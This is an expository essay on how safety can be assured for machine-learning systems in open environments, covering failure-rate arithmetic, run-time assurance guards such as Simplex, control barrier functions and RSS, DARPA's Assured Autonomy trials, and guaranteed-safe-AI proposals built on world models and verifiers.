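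The two numbers in this comparison measure different things. One is the share of photographs for which the right label is among a network's five best guesses. That figure is also old, from a paper Tan and Le published in 2019. The comparison gives no unit for the other number, but in aviation, where it is best known, it is the rate of one kind of catastrophic failure per hour of flight.

Getting from one number to the other requires knowing how errors combine. Suppose that a car's camera takes ten pictures a second and that its detector misses a pedestrian in 3% of them. If the errors are independent, the detector will miss her in all ten pictures with probability $0.03^{10}$, or about $6 \times 10^{-16}$. If whatever hides her in one picture, such as a coat that matches the wall behind her, also hides her in the other nine, the probability is 3%. The true probability lies somewhere between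 these two values, which are almost 14 orders of magnitude apart, and accuracy on separate photographs does not show where.

The consequences of errors also vary. Mistaking one breed of dog for another counts as an error on ImageNet but makes no difference to a car that has to avoid both. Failing to detect a distant pedestrian in a single frame usually does no harm either, because the car will capture many more frames before it reaches her.

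The figures show that nobody can put a bare image classifier in charge of something dangerous and cite its benchmark score as evidence of safety. They don't show that a whole vehicle cannot reach a very low failure rate, and the National Academies don't claim that they do. The Academies describe the engineer's task as building a system that achieves the required rate even though its learned components cannot, for instance by adding radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) for when the camera fails. This would be easy if the sensors failed independently, since two that each miss one pedestrian in 10,000 would together miss one in 100 million. But Bloomfield and Rushby warn that such independence cannot feasibly be validated to the level required, and that there is no strong reason to believe in it, because some situations are hard for every sensor.

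### Why testing does not fill the gap

Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that, with no other information about a system, it would take about 115,000 years of testing to support a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour. Aircraft makers need far less testing because examining the design has already given them strong reasons to think that few faults remain, and the tests only have to confirm this. The grounds for thinking so are much weaker for a learned component.

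Testing also depends on the description of the environment, because nobody can draw a fair sample from conditions they cannot describe. Driving the car around the city and recording what it encounters avoids the need for a list, but samples only the city as it is now. The National Academies identify a similar dependence in software meant to recognise novelty: it works only if the training data already vary in all the ways that matter, and nobody can check that before deployment.

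On the evidence so far, the premise about testing holds for targets near $10^{-9}$. At looser targets, whether it holds depends on how many miles a company can drive and how quickly the roads and the software change.

### Assurance uncertainty

Burton and Herd, in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, describe how what they call assurance uncertainty accumulates. The environment is complex and partly unknown, the machine's sensors are noisy and have blind spots, and its decision-making is itself complicated. Burton and McDermid define assurance uncertainty as a lack of knowledge about whether an assurance argument is complete and valid. The doubt may concern the evidence, the reasoning, whether the top claim is the right one, or whether that claim will hold over time.

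Complexity adds to the doubt because it produces behaviour that nobody would predict from knowing the parts and their interactions. For example, five robotaxis might each stop correctly for a fallen branch but together block the street, so that an ambulance cannot get through. A safety case for each car might contain no errors and still omit this hazard.

*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers at TU Braunschweig and engineers from companies including Mercedes-Benz and MAN, adapts the same model but replaces Burton and Herd's assurance uncertainty with residual risk. Nolte and colleagues hold that engineers can reduce this risk but never eliminate it, because some uncertainty about an open world always remains. They also dispute the idea that machine learning alone upsets established verification, since a programmer who writes driving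 rules by hand has to foresee what the car will meet too.

This is persuasive, but being unable to eliminate doubt doesn't make high-confidence assurance unattainable. Lifts have residual risk too, and the automotive standards that the paper cites define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. A better argument for pessimism is that it is hard to put an upper limit on the doubt. ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise even when nothing in the car is broken, requires developers to search for conditions that make the system misbehave and then to argue that few unknown ones remain. Burton and McDermid point out that it gives no guidance on quantifying "few".

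The missing number matters a great deal. Suppose that a team calculates a failure rate of $10^{-8}$ per hour from every condition on its list. It is 99% sure that the list is good enough, and thinks that the rate would be $10^{-5}$ if it is not. The overall rate is then

$$0.99 \times 10^{-8} + 0.01 \times 10^{-5} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-7},$$

which is eleven times the calculated one. Nearly all of the risk comes from the 1% doubt, so perfecting the car's response to every listed condition would hardly change the total. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes how Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building assurance cases, can carry confidence from the evidence up to the main claim. But somebody still has to supply the 1% and defend it.

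In *Closing the gaps*, a white paper from the University of York and the Fraunhofer institute, Burton and McDermid say that systems that can independently adapt their own goals should not be considered for safety-related tasks in open and dynamic settings, because assuring that the new goals are appropriate adds uncertainty. This exclusion is narrower than the pessimists' conclusion. It would apply to a robotaxi that came to value punctuality over keeping its distance from cyclists, but not to one that only chooses its own route to the station.

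The white paper also leaves aside artificial general intelligence and end-to-end machine learning, in which a learned system does the whole job from sensing to acting. It says that both need much more research and public debate, but it does not recommend against using them. For automated driving in general, it describes tolerable risk as unachievable unless people deal with the uncertainties it identifies, and most of the paper is about how to do so. According to the paper, the degree of openness that people can safely manage is likely to change as design and assurance improve.

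### Humans, aircraft and the kinds of guarantee

One reply is that society licenses human drivers without any such proof. Nobody would qualify if a licence required a thorough understanding of how the person drives, since there is no specification for how a seventeen-year-old recognises a pedestrian, and the examiner watches her drive for less than an hour.

Defenders of the argument can answer that the examiner already knows a great deal about people. A century of traffic records shows roughly how those who pass the test go on to drive, so an hour with one candidate only has to establish that she is fairly typical of a familiar population. The same hour would reveal little about a new kind of machine. Bloomfield and Rushby caution that human accidents are not necessarily good models for the failures of an autonomous system. For example, a small sticker on a traffic sign can make an image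 classifier misread it, though few human drivers would be fooled. A software fault may also be present in thousands of cars at once, whereas one driver's blind spot endangers only the people near one car.

These answers explain why a driving test would not be enough for a machine, but they do not show that safety always requires understanding how the driver works. Confidence in human drivers is justified by a long record, and a driverless fleet can build up its own, although a software update may make some of it out of date. However, the comparison supports only a human level of safety. The death rate with human drivers is far above $10^{-9}$ per hour, so anyone who thinks the public will demand that figure can accept this reply and still doubt that high-confidence assurance is attainable.

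Aircraft meet the strict standard and fly through storms, birds and volcanic ash, which makes them look like a better counterexample, but much of that openness never reaches the software. Gusts reach a flight-control computer as changes in a few physical quantities, such as airspeed and the angle of the wing to the air, so it does not have to recognise a thunderstorm by sight. A car has no similarly short list of measurements for distinguishing a bin by the kerb from a crouching child.

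Bloomfield and Rushby would add that aviation investigates its incidents and corrects what it finds, grounding a fleet if necessary, as the FAA did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. That example also counts somewhat against the classical view. Bloomfield and Rushby list the crashes involving MCAS, the aircraft's automatic trim function, among failures that often come from interactions nobody anticipated. Certifiers had approved the design, so they understood it less completely than they supposed. The aviation standard therefore already relies on good understanding beforehand and prompt correction afterwards. Builders of machines for open environments could aim for the same combination, although they would start with much less understanding.

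The argument is strongest against a proof that the whole machine is safe throughout an open environment. It leaves room for a statistical bound at a less demanding failure rate, or for a reasoned case that sets out the remaining doubts so that an assessor can decide whether they are small enough.

Defenders of this position argue that a statistical bound on failures does not provide high confidence, because it holds only while the future resembles the sample, and the assessor cannot count the conditions that nobody thought of. Bloomfield and Rushby would accept an assurance case only if no credible new information would change its verdict and any remaining doubts posed negligible risk. A case that relied on a learned pedestrian detector in a busy street would not meet that standard today.

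But the standard applies to the case for the whole machine, which need not rely on its detector alone. The argument is strong against placing classical confidence in a learned component but much weaker against a vehicle that contains one. Bloomfield and Rushby think some such vehicles can still achieve strong assurance if simpler, conventionally engineered parts can override the learned ones.

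## The view that a simpler guard can make an untrusted system safe

The idea that a simple mechanism can override a controller nobody understands has a working precedent in the F-16, where the controller is a human pilot. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft shouted over the radio to recover. Then the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in use on these jets for less than two years, rolled the wings level and pulled out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

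*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce guards, or run time assurance. Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path and acts when a crash is imminent. It doesn't require a verified pilot or an account of how pilots think. Similarly, if a small, verified mechanism can always stop a machine in time, the guarantee holds without anyone understanding the machine's main controller, whether that is a student, a neural network or a random number generator.

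This would answer much of the pessimists' argument. The guard is no harder to verify when the controller is a network with a billion weights than when it is one with a thousand, and engineers don't have to repeat the verification when they retrain the network. *Panel Summaries and Notes* (Humphrey, Shrobe and colleagues, 2019) summarises a 2019 workshop at which a safety panel thought that engineers may need such a framework wherever they cannot verify that an autonomous system is safe enough.

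Hobbs and colleagues add that even with a guard, some confidence in the controller is still necessary. Suppose that a guard fails once in a million interventions. If it has to intervene every hour, the machine has an accident about once in a million hours. If a better controller reduces interventions to one every thousand hours, the same guard allows an accident only about once in a billion hours.

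### How the guard takes over

In the Simplex architecture, a common design for guards, control passes between two controllers:

1. The untrusted controller proposes a command, such as "carry on at 1.5 metres per second".
2. A monitor measures the state of the machine and works out whether a trusted backup controller could still keep it safe if the command ran until the next check.
3. If so, the command goes through unchanged.
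4. If not, the switching condition is met and the backup takes over. It does one simple thing reliably, such as braking to a halt.

The parcel robot needs 1.05 metres to stop from its top speed, including its reaction time. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.15 metres before the next check, so the backup has to take over when an obstacle comes within 1.20 metres.

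The monitor has to switch well before anything has gone wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. They distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state in which the car has not hit the wall, from the safe set, which contains only those states from which it can still avoid hitting it. A guard has to keep the machine inside the safe set.

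The backup also needs somewhere safe to take the machine. A helicopter can land, an aeroplane can circle, and a spacecraft can enter an orbit that stays clear of other spacecraft. A car can stop, but a stopped car is not always safe.

ASTM International, a standards body, published a form of this architecture for drones as F3269-17. The standard calls the untrusted part a "complex function" and requires monitors that keep the aircraft's behaviour within safe bounds. Cofer (2020), an engineer at Collins Aerospace, describes the regulatory aim in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*. If the FAA accepts the monitors and the architecture, a manufacturer can keep improving the complex function without recertifying the whole aircraft. He lists four things to monitor: the network's inputs, internal activity and outputs, and the state of the aircraft. He also asks whether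 engineers can build monitors and a backup that are simpler to verify than the network they guard.

### Control barrier functions

A Simplex guard does nothing until the last moment and then takes over completely. Passengers would find this unpleasant, and a smoother kind of guard adjusts each command only as much as safety requires. The usual tool is the control barrier function, a formula $h(x)$ for the safety margin that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The name comes from optimisation, where, as the *Survey Paper on Control Barrier Functions* (2024) explains, mathematicians add "barrier" terms to a cost to keep solutions out of undesirable regions. The guard accepts a command $u$ only if

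$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}(x)\,F(x,u) \ge -\alpha\,h(x).$$

Here $x$ is the state of the machine, such as its distance from a wall and its speed. $F(x,u)$ is a model's prediction of how fast those numbers will change under the command $u$, and $\partial h/\partial x$ is how much the margin changes with each of them. The left side is the rate at which the margin grows or shrinks. Engineers choose the positive number $\alpha$, which limits how fast the margin may shrink. The allowed rate falls as the margin gets smaller and reaches zero at the edge of the safe set, where $h = 0$.

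For a robot heading straight for a wall, with distance $d$, speed $v$ and maximum braking $a$, the margin is the distance left over after an emergency stop, $h = d - v^2/2a$. The condition then reduces to

$$u \le a\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right),$$

where $u$ is the robot's acceleration. Take $v = 1.5$ metres per second, $a = 1.5$ metres per second squared and $\alpha = 1$ per second, and ignore the reaction time. At 2.25 metres from the wall, the robot may hold its speed but not increase it. If it is still doing 1.5 metres per second at 1.5 metres, it must brake at half strength or more, and at 0.75 metres it must brake fully. At each moment, the guard picks the permitted command closest to the one the controller wanted.

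*Control Barrier Functions* (2019) sets out the theory and applies it to car safety systems and to a robot walking across stepping stones. Finding a suitable $h$ is often the hard part. According to Hobbs and colleagues, methods for computing safe sets generally do not scale to complex machines, and the sets they find may be much smaller than the true ones, in which case the guard intervenes unnecessarily. The alternative is to simulate the backup's manoeuvre during operation and check that it ends safely, but the prediction can become less accurate further into the future.

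Guards can also conflict. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) considers a neural-network autopilot for formation flight with one guard against collisions and another that keeps the aircraft inside a geofence, a boundary defined in software. If the lead aircraft drifts towards a wingman who is already at the geofence, the two guards may command opposite turns. Someone has to find such cases in advance and decide which guard takes priority.

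### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of guard rules for driverless cars, avoids many such conflicts by design. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS is meant to ensure that the car never causes an accident, provided that other road users behave within reasonable limits. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in one, since a car hemmed in on a motorway cannot prevent other cars from hitting it. Its rules include not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is limited.

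The first of these rules requires a following distance of at least

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f},$$

or zero if this is negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the rear car's response time and $a$ its greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car can brake at $b_r$ or harder, and the front car brakes at $b_f$ or less. The formula describes a bad moment: the front car brakes as hard as the rules assume it can, while the rear car is still speeding up.

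Let both cars travel at 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of up to 3 metres per second squared, rear braking of at least 4 and front braking of at most 8. The distance is then

$$10 + 0.375 + 57.8 - 25 \approx 43 \text{ metres}.$$

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the one in front. The proof starts with a parked car, which has not hit anything. Once the car is moving, it can hit the car ahead only if the gap first shrinks to the minimum, when it must brake and has just enough room to stop. Either the gap becomes safe again or the car stops, and the argument repeats. Each neighbouring car sets a limit on acceleration, so obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. The researchers point out that this approach would fail if the rules also required a car to speed up when someone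 approached fast from behind. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a computer-checked proof of the rules for distance along the lane.

On a slippery road, the rear car might brake at only 2 metres per second squared, and it would need a gap of about 101 metres. If it kept a gap of only 43 metres and the front car braked at 8, it would hit the stationary car at about 15 metres per second, or 34 miles per hour. The theorem would still be true, because it assumes that the rear car can brake harder than this.

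The front car can break the assumptions too. If it hits a lorry and stops dead, the following distance has to be 68 metres. Assuming every car ahead might do this would be safer, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would prevent a normal flow of traffic, so they want regulators to set the values. How often the theorem applies therefore depends partly on how much delay the public will accept. They also suggest different values for rain, ice and snow, which would require the car to detect those conditions.

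### What the guard has to recognise

The case for guards is weakest when the guard itself needs machine learning to perceive its surroundings. A guard that keeps a drone inside a geofence needs only the drone's position, which conventional navigation equipment can supply. The F-16's guard can use a stored map because the terrain is fixed. On a street, a guard needs the locations of pedestrians, which usually come from a neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore distinguish guards that use no machine learning, which engineers can assure in the conventional way, from guards that depend on it for perception, which engineers cannot assure that way.

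RSS as usually described has the second problem, because it checks the car's planned actions against the same picture of the surroundings that the main controller uses. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, a plan that would hit her can pass the check. The proof of the rules does not cover this case, because it assumes a correct list of what is on the road.

One option is to give the guard its own, cruder perception. An automatic emergency brake with conventional software might react to anything solid ahead without classifying it, but it would then also brake for things it should ignore. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that forward collisions are not the only hazard. A study of 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers sorted them into 37 categories. Tests by the American Automobile Association found existing emergency brakes somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and not at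 all effective against sideways collisions at junctions.

A guard may not need to know how a danger arose. There may be thousands of ways for an accident to begin, but at the last second a car can do little except brake or swerve. On his page at SRI, a Californian research institute, Rushby mentions hearing of a set of scenarios in which 26 cases covered half of all pedestrian accidents and the other half took 5,287. If those figures are roughly right, a guard that responds to an imminent impact has a great advantage over one that has to recognise each scenario. But it still has to detect the pedestrian early enough to brake or swerve.

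A car's own sensors cannot detect some hazards. At the 2019 workshop, Todd Humphreys gave the example of a car that pulls out to pass a bus at a green light and hits a pedestrian hidden by the bus. He thought that cars would have to share what their sensors detect, drive uncomfortably slowly (under 25 miles per hour, according to the notes by Humphrey and colleagues), or crash. A guard could impose that speed limit without recognising anything, but the journey would be slower.

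A mechanism that can override other controls can itself cause accidents. The history of MCAS, the trim function involved in the 737 MAX crashes, is relevant to guards, although MCAS was not guarding against a learned controller. According to Rushby, Boeing originally designed it to act only when both the angle of the wing to the air and the force on the aircraft were extreme. Boeing later removed the force condition, after which one faulty sensor could make MCAS push the nose down in ordinary flight. As far as Rushby knew, the software met its requirements. Verifying a guard's code would not reveal this kind of mistake in the requirements themselves.

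### Why a second channel disappoints

The obvious remedy is to give the guard its own perception system, with different sensors and software. This system could be much simpler than the main one. The main system has to tell a cyclist from a pedestrian and predict where each is going, while the guard might only need to detect objects, without classifying them, and keep a generous distance from them.

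Two systems that each miss one pedestrian in 10,000 together miss only one in 100 million if their failures are independent. The combined miss rate rises quickly if they share some failures.

| Share of each system's failures common to both | Probability that both miss her |
|---|---|
| None | $10^{-8}$ |
| 0.01% | $2 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| 1% | $10^{-6}$ |
| 10% | $10^{-5}$ |

If the two systems share 1% of their failures, they fail together 100 times more often than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. Adding a third system that fails in the same circumstances would hardly help, because it would miss the same person. Fog, glare and a dark coat at night could all cause shared failures, and showing that these make up less than 0.01% of all failures would require an enormous number of encounters.

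RSS itself depends on sensing systems failing independently. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for $10^{-9}$ deaths per hour, which they say would take about a billion hours of driving to demonstrate directly. They propose using independent sensing systems so that about 100,000 hours of recorded data would be enough. If a system ran for 100,000 hours without a failure, we could be 95% confident that its failure rate was below roughly $3 \times 10^{-5}$ per hour. Two independent systems at that rate would both fail in the same hour with probability of about $9 \times 10^{-10}$. If 1% of their failures were shared, that probability would be about $3 \times 10^{-7}$, or 300 times the target.

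A conventionally engineered guard can do better because engineers may have grounds to believe that it contains no faults. If they are 99% sure of this and the main system fails once in 10,000 encounters, the two would fail together at most once in a million encounters on average, even if a faulty guard failed every time it was needed. This calculation requires no assumption about which situations are hard, and more confidence in the guard lowers the figure further. Nobody has grounds to believe that a learned perception system is free of faults, so the argument applies only when the guard doesn't need one.

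Bloomfield and Rushby still see a use for a second learned system. Nuclear plants have a control system, a limitation system that keeps the plant within safe bounds while it runs, and a shutdown system that assurance mainly depends on. The middle layer makes expensive shutdowns rare. In a car, the main system might classify an object as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. The emergency guard would then detect an obstruction and brake hard, but a cautious middle layer could have changed lanes already. This layer can be useful without being very reliable, because the emergency guard backs it up.

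### Smaller domains and perception contracts

They also propose dividing the operational design domain into micro-ODDs, each narrow enough for a guard without machine learning. In slow, dense traffic, forward-looking radar and emergency braking might be enough. On a fast road, the guard could look further ahead with cameras and conventional image processing, and respond by controlling the car's speed. A detector would recognise the current micro-ODD and select the matching guard.

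This brings some of the advantages of a structured environment to an open one, since each guard has fewer conditions to handle. But the detector also needs assurance. Bloomfield and Rushby think its task is simple enough for this to be conceivable. That seems plausible for telling a motorway from a car park. It seems less plausible when an accident has left people walking between the cars on a motorway, because a detector that relied on the map would choose the wrong guard.

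A perception contract instead states how wrong the perception system may be, and engineers prove the rest of the machine safe for any error within that limit. For example, if a car never overestimates the gap ahead by more than 10%, a measured gap of 47.5 metres means the true gap is at least 43 metres. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) works back from the safety requirements of an aircraft taxiing system to the assumptions that the neural network processing its camera images must satisfy.

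Contracts turn the vague question of whether perception is good enough into one that people can test, but they don't answer it. Testers may find that the error stays below 10% in 99.9% of frames, but the proof requires this in every frame, so the combined guarantee is statistical. A missed car is a worse problem, because a limit on distance error doesn't apply to an object that the system never reports. Bloomfield and Rushby cite work that verifies contracts for detecting traffic lanes, but add that software without machine learning can also do this.

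### What DARPA's programme achieved

Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, applied several of these ideas to real vehicles. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the results of the programme's first phase, after 18 months of work.

The best-documented case is TaxiNet, an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line while it taxis. A camera on the wing films the ground ahead, and a 24-layer neural network uses the images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line in metres and its heading error in degrees. A conventional controller steers using those estimates. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) sets the safety limit at 2 metres to either side of the line.

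Cofer's team added three monitors that estimate the same distance as the network in other ways. One uses GPS, another finds the centre line with conventional image processing, and the third adds up measurements from inertial sensors. Software selects the monitor with the highest confidence and commands the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt. The team generated this software from formal specifications, with a proof that it was correct. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates.

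To test the guard, the team trained the network badly on purpose. They trained it only on morning images and ran the system at four in the afternoon, then trained it only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened both times. DARPA also reports that, in an exercise with a small test aircraft, the assurance software detected an obstacle and steered round it, and stopped the aircraft when the camera's view was degraded or blocked.

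The demonstration succeeded partly because the aircraft could stop, the runway was on a map, and GPS measured the same quantity that the network estimated. A pavement robot cannot use GPS to measure its distance to the nearest child. Even on the airfield, the fallback monitors have limits. If GPS fails and the line is hidden, an error of 0.01 metres per second squared in the measured sideways acceleration produces a position error of 2 metres after 20 seconds, which uses up the entire safety limit.

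The underwater vehicle had a harder task because it had to follow a pipe or cable on the seabed without GPS while avoiding obstacles. Farrell and colleagues describe this case study, which used a low-cost BlueROV. Neural networks label the parts of each sonar image, and engineers verified properties of those networks and of parts of the whole control loop. During the mission, the software also computes where the vehicle could end up, given the uncertainty about its surroundings. For instance, if the current might push the vehicle at up to 0.2 metres per second either way, its position after ten seconds without correction is uncertain by 2 metres in each direction, and the planner has to choose a path that keeps that whole region clear of obstacles. In DARPA's tests, an underwater vehicle inspected seabed structures without a map and did in one mission what would otherwise have taken several.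 DARPA says this saved significant time and energy but gives no figures.

On land, researchers from HRL Laboratories fitted an MRZR, a military off-road vehicle, with a learned system that sorts laser measurements into ground and not ground. They verified mathematical properties of this system and added a monitor that measures how far the vehicle departs from its model. The vehicle had to follow a planned path and steer around obstacles. Recognizing what is not ground is much easier than recognizing a pedestrian, and it may be enough for a guard that only has to avoid collisions. However, the "not ground" category also includes tall grass, which the vehicle might be able to drive through.

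DARPA reports no failure rates for any of these vehicles, and they would be hard to estimate from staged faults. If a guard caught all 20 of 20 injected faults, the 95% upper limit on its chance of missing the next one would still be 14%, and only if real faults resemble the ones its designers thought to inject. The programme's manager, Sandeep Neema, said important work remained before the technology could be eligible for real-world use, including better coverage of hazards and more robustness to changes in the environment.

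Most later trials have been in the air. The programme's second phase dealt with avoiding other aircraft, using a guard that had to ensure separation given assumptions about how the traffic behaves. Cofer and colleagues later flight-tested a collision-avoidance network with run-time assurance. Ancel et al. (2024) describe a NASA flight campaign in which onboard software, built on the same approach, first assessed hazards such as the risk of losing control and then, in a second set of tests, commanded manoeuvres in response. Flight suits guards well because instruments supply much of the information they need, other aircraft often broadcast their positions, and there is usually empty space to turn into. On a city street, a guard has to find that space among people who don't broadcast their positions and who may move into it a second later.

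## The view that safety can be proved against a model of the world

A guard usually checks for one kind of danger, such as rising ground or an obstacle ahead. Some researchers want a broader guarantee. They would write a mathematical model of the machine's surroundings, including people, and let the machine act only after software has shown that the action is safe enough under that model.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call this approach guaranteed safe AI. The 17 researchers, among them Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, describe three parts:

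- A world model describes mathematically how the system affects the world.
- A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

The specification should reflect how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. The parcel robot's braking proof also used a specification and a small world model but covered only one hazard.

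Dalrymple and colleagues think that high confidence needs something like this because test results can go out of date. For example, people may drive more aggressively around driverless cars once they get used to them. The researchers compare AI with bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within the decade when built in the 1870s. Better theory later cut failures to under 0.4% per decade. The comparison makes the proposal look somewhat better than it is, since a bridge stays in one place and carries fairly few kinds of load.

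As with a guard, nobody has to understand the controller, because the verifier checks the controller's proposed actions. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are simpler than a strategy for playing it well. It may therefore be easier to write a readable model of the world than to make a capable controller readable. They leave open whether this holds in any given domain. A street is a harder case than chess because a model of it has to cover whatever people might do.

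### One crossing, from proposal to certificate

Suppose the parcel robot reaches the mouth of an alley. Its controller proposes driving 3 metres across at 1.5 metres per second, which takes two seconds.

The world model has to cover what people in the alley might do meanwhile. Nobody can predict what a stranger will do, so the model allows any movement at up to 2.5 metres per second, a jogging pace, and assigns no probabilities to these movements. Dalrymple and colleagues call this nondeterminism. The verifier has to show that the action is safe for every behaviour the model allows. The model also contains one probability, which comes from test records. The detector misses somebody nearby on at most one crossing in 200,000.

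The specification says that the robot may touch a person while it is moving on at most one crossing in 100,000.

The verifier now combines the two. A person can cover at most 5 metres in two seconds. With another 0.5 metres allowed for the robot's width and measurement error, nobody who starts more than 5.5 metres from the robot's path can reach it. If the detector reports nobody within that distance, the robot can touch someone only if the detector has missed them. The verifier assumes that everyone the detector misses walks into the robot, which limits the probability of contact to one in 200,000. That satisfies the specification, so the crossing goes ahead. If someone is standing 4 metres away, the verifier finds a behaviour that would break the rule, such as walking briskly at the robot, and rejects the action. The robot then waits, which is always allowed because the rule covers only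 a moving robot.

This certificate is stricter than any guess about the stranger's intentions, but it depends on the speed limit of 2.5 metres per second. Including a sprinter at 5 metres per second would mean keeping 10.5 metres clear, and on a busy street the robot might never move. Limiting the set to a walking pace of 1.6 metres per second would reduce the distance to 3.7 metres, but then the proof wouldn't cover joggers. Somebody still has to decide which behaviours to include. The one-in-200,000 figure is also a statistic, so the result is only as reliable as the tests behind it.

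### Uncertainty with and without probabilities

Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to handle two kinds of uncertainty. Bayesian uncertainty is the kind that people can put a probability on, such as the chance that the pavement is icy. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is the kind that they can't, such as what the stranger will do. One way to combine them is

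$$P(\text{harm}) \le \sum_T P(T \mid D)\,\max_{b \in B_T} P(\text{harm} \mid T, b).$$

Each $T$ is a theory of how the world works, $P(T \mid D)$ is its probability given the data $D$, and $B_T$ is the set of behaviours it allows. For each theory, the formula takes the maximum over $B_T$, which is the worst case, and then averages these worst cases over all the theories, weighted by their probabilities.

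For the crossing, take two theories. With probability 0.999 the ground is dry, and the worst-case chance of contact is 1 in 200,000, as before. With probability 0.001 there is ice, on which the robot may slide, and the worst-case chance is 1 in 100. The limit is then

$$0.999 \times 0.000005 + 0.001 \times 0.01 \approx 0.000015,$$

or about 1 in 67,000. The specification allows 1 in 100,000, so the verifier now rejects a crossing that it accepted when the model left out ice. The robot could slow down or measure the grip of its wheels to make ice less probable.

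This covers two of the gaps that Burton and McDermid identified, hazards of known probability and hazards that people can only describe as scenarios. It helps less with conditions that nobody thought of. A wide set of behaviours can include some of these by accident. For example, the limit of 2.5 metres per second includes a man chasing his hat. But the sum includes only theories that a person or a program has put into it.

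A model can also include a probability that it is itself wrong. In a simple case given by Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a plan proved safe for $n$ steps should be safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. At ten steps a second, an hour has 36,000 steps, so with $\epsilon$ at one in a million, the guarantee for the hour is only 96.5%. To bring the remaining doubt down to $10^{-9}$, $\epsilon$ would have to be about $3 \times 10^{-14}$, and it is hard to see how anyone could justify such a figure for a street. The bound is pessimistic because a wrong model doesn't always lead to an accident, but a sound bound has to allow for the possibility that it does.

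### Grades of strength

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if people managed to build it.

| Part | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 0: none, so the assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
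| Specification (0 to 7) | 1: a pool of human judges goes by intuition | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a sound limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

They say that strong guarantees need a verifier at Level 8 or above. At Level 8, a formula gives the share of possibilities that a search has covered when it stops. The crossing has a Level 3 specification, and its verifier is at Level 10 because the proof fits in a paragraph. Its world model would reach Level 3 if experts audited the speed limit and the miss rate.

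A high level for one part does not make up for a low level in another. A Level 1 world model is a simulator trained on data, and nobody can inspect its workings. Pairing it with a Level 9 verifier, which gives a sound limit on failure, would produce a rigorous result about a simulator nobody understands. At the other extreme, Level 5 requires a property to hold in every possible world, and only some properties can. Engineers can prove that a program never writes outside its own memory, whatever its inputs, but hardly any useful claim about a pavement holds in every possible world.

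AI may help most with the verifier. Proofs are hard to find but easy to check, and a trustworthy checker may need only a few hundred lines of code. Dalrymple and colleagues would therefore let untrusted AI systems search for proofs. One of the paper's co-authors gives an example in *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. A neural network had learned to add numbers, and an automated method turned what it had learned into ordinary program code. The researchers then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. The speaker calls this a toy example. Addition also has an exact definition, unlike "pedestrian", and larger networks are much harder to verify.

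### Why the authors think openness is manageable

Under this proposal, the model of the world needs only as much detail as the specification requires, and its parts can differ in rigour. Engineers might model a car's sensors precisely but describe pedestrians only by how fast they can move. A cruder description can even be safer, as long as it includes everything that might happen.

For driverless cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a rulebook that ranks rules by priority and a world model built from scenarios, each with models of the other road users, the road layout, the weather and the time of day. Some of these models would come from experts and some from data. The full guarantee would apply only in those scenarios. Monitors would check during driving whether the model's assumptions still held. If they didn't, a backup system with fewer rules and weaker assumptions about its surroundings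 would take over, so a weaker guarantee would still apply outside the scenarios.

They would also limit how much time the proof has to cover. The verifier could approve the next few seconds and then check again, rather than prove that a robot will be safe all year. This makes the proof easier and limits how far reality can drift from the model. As with any guard, the approach works only if each approved action leaves the robot with a safe next action.

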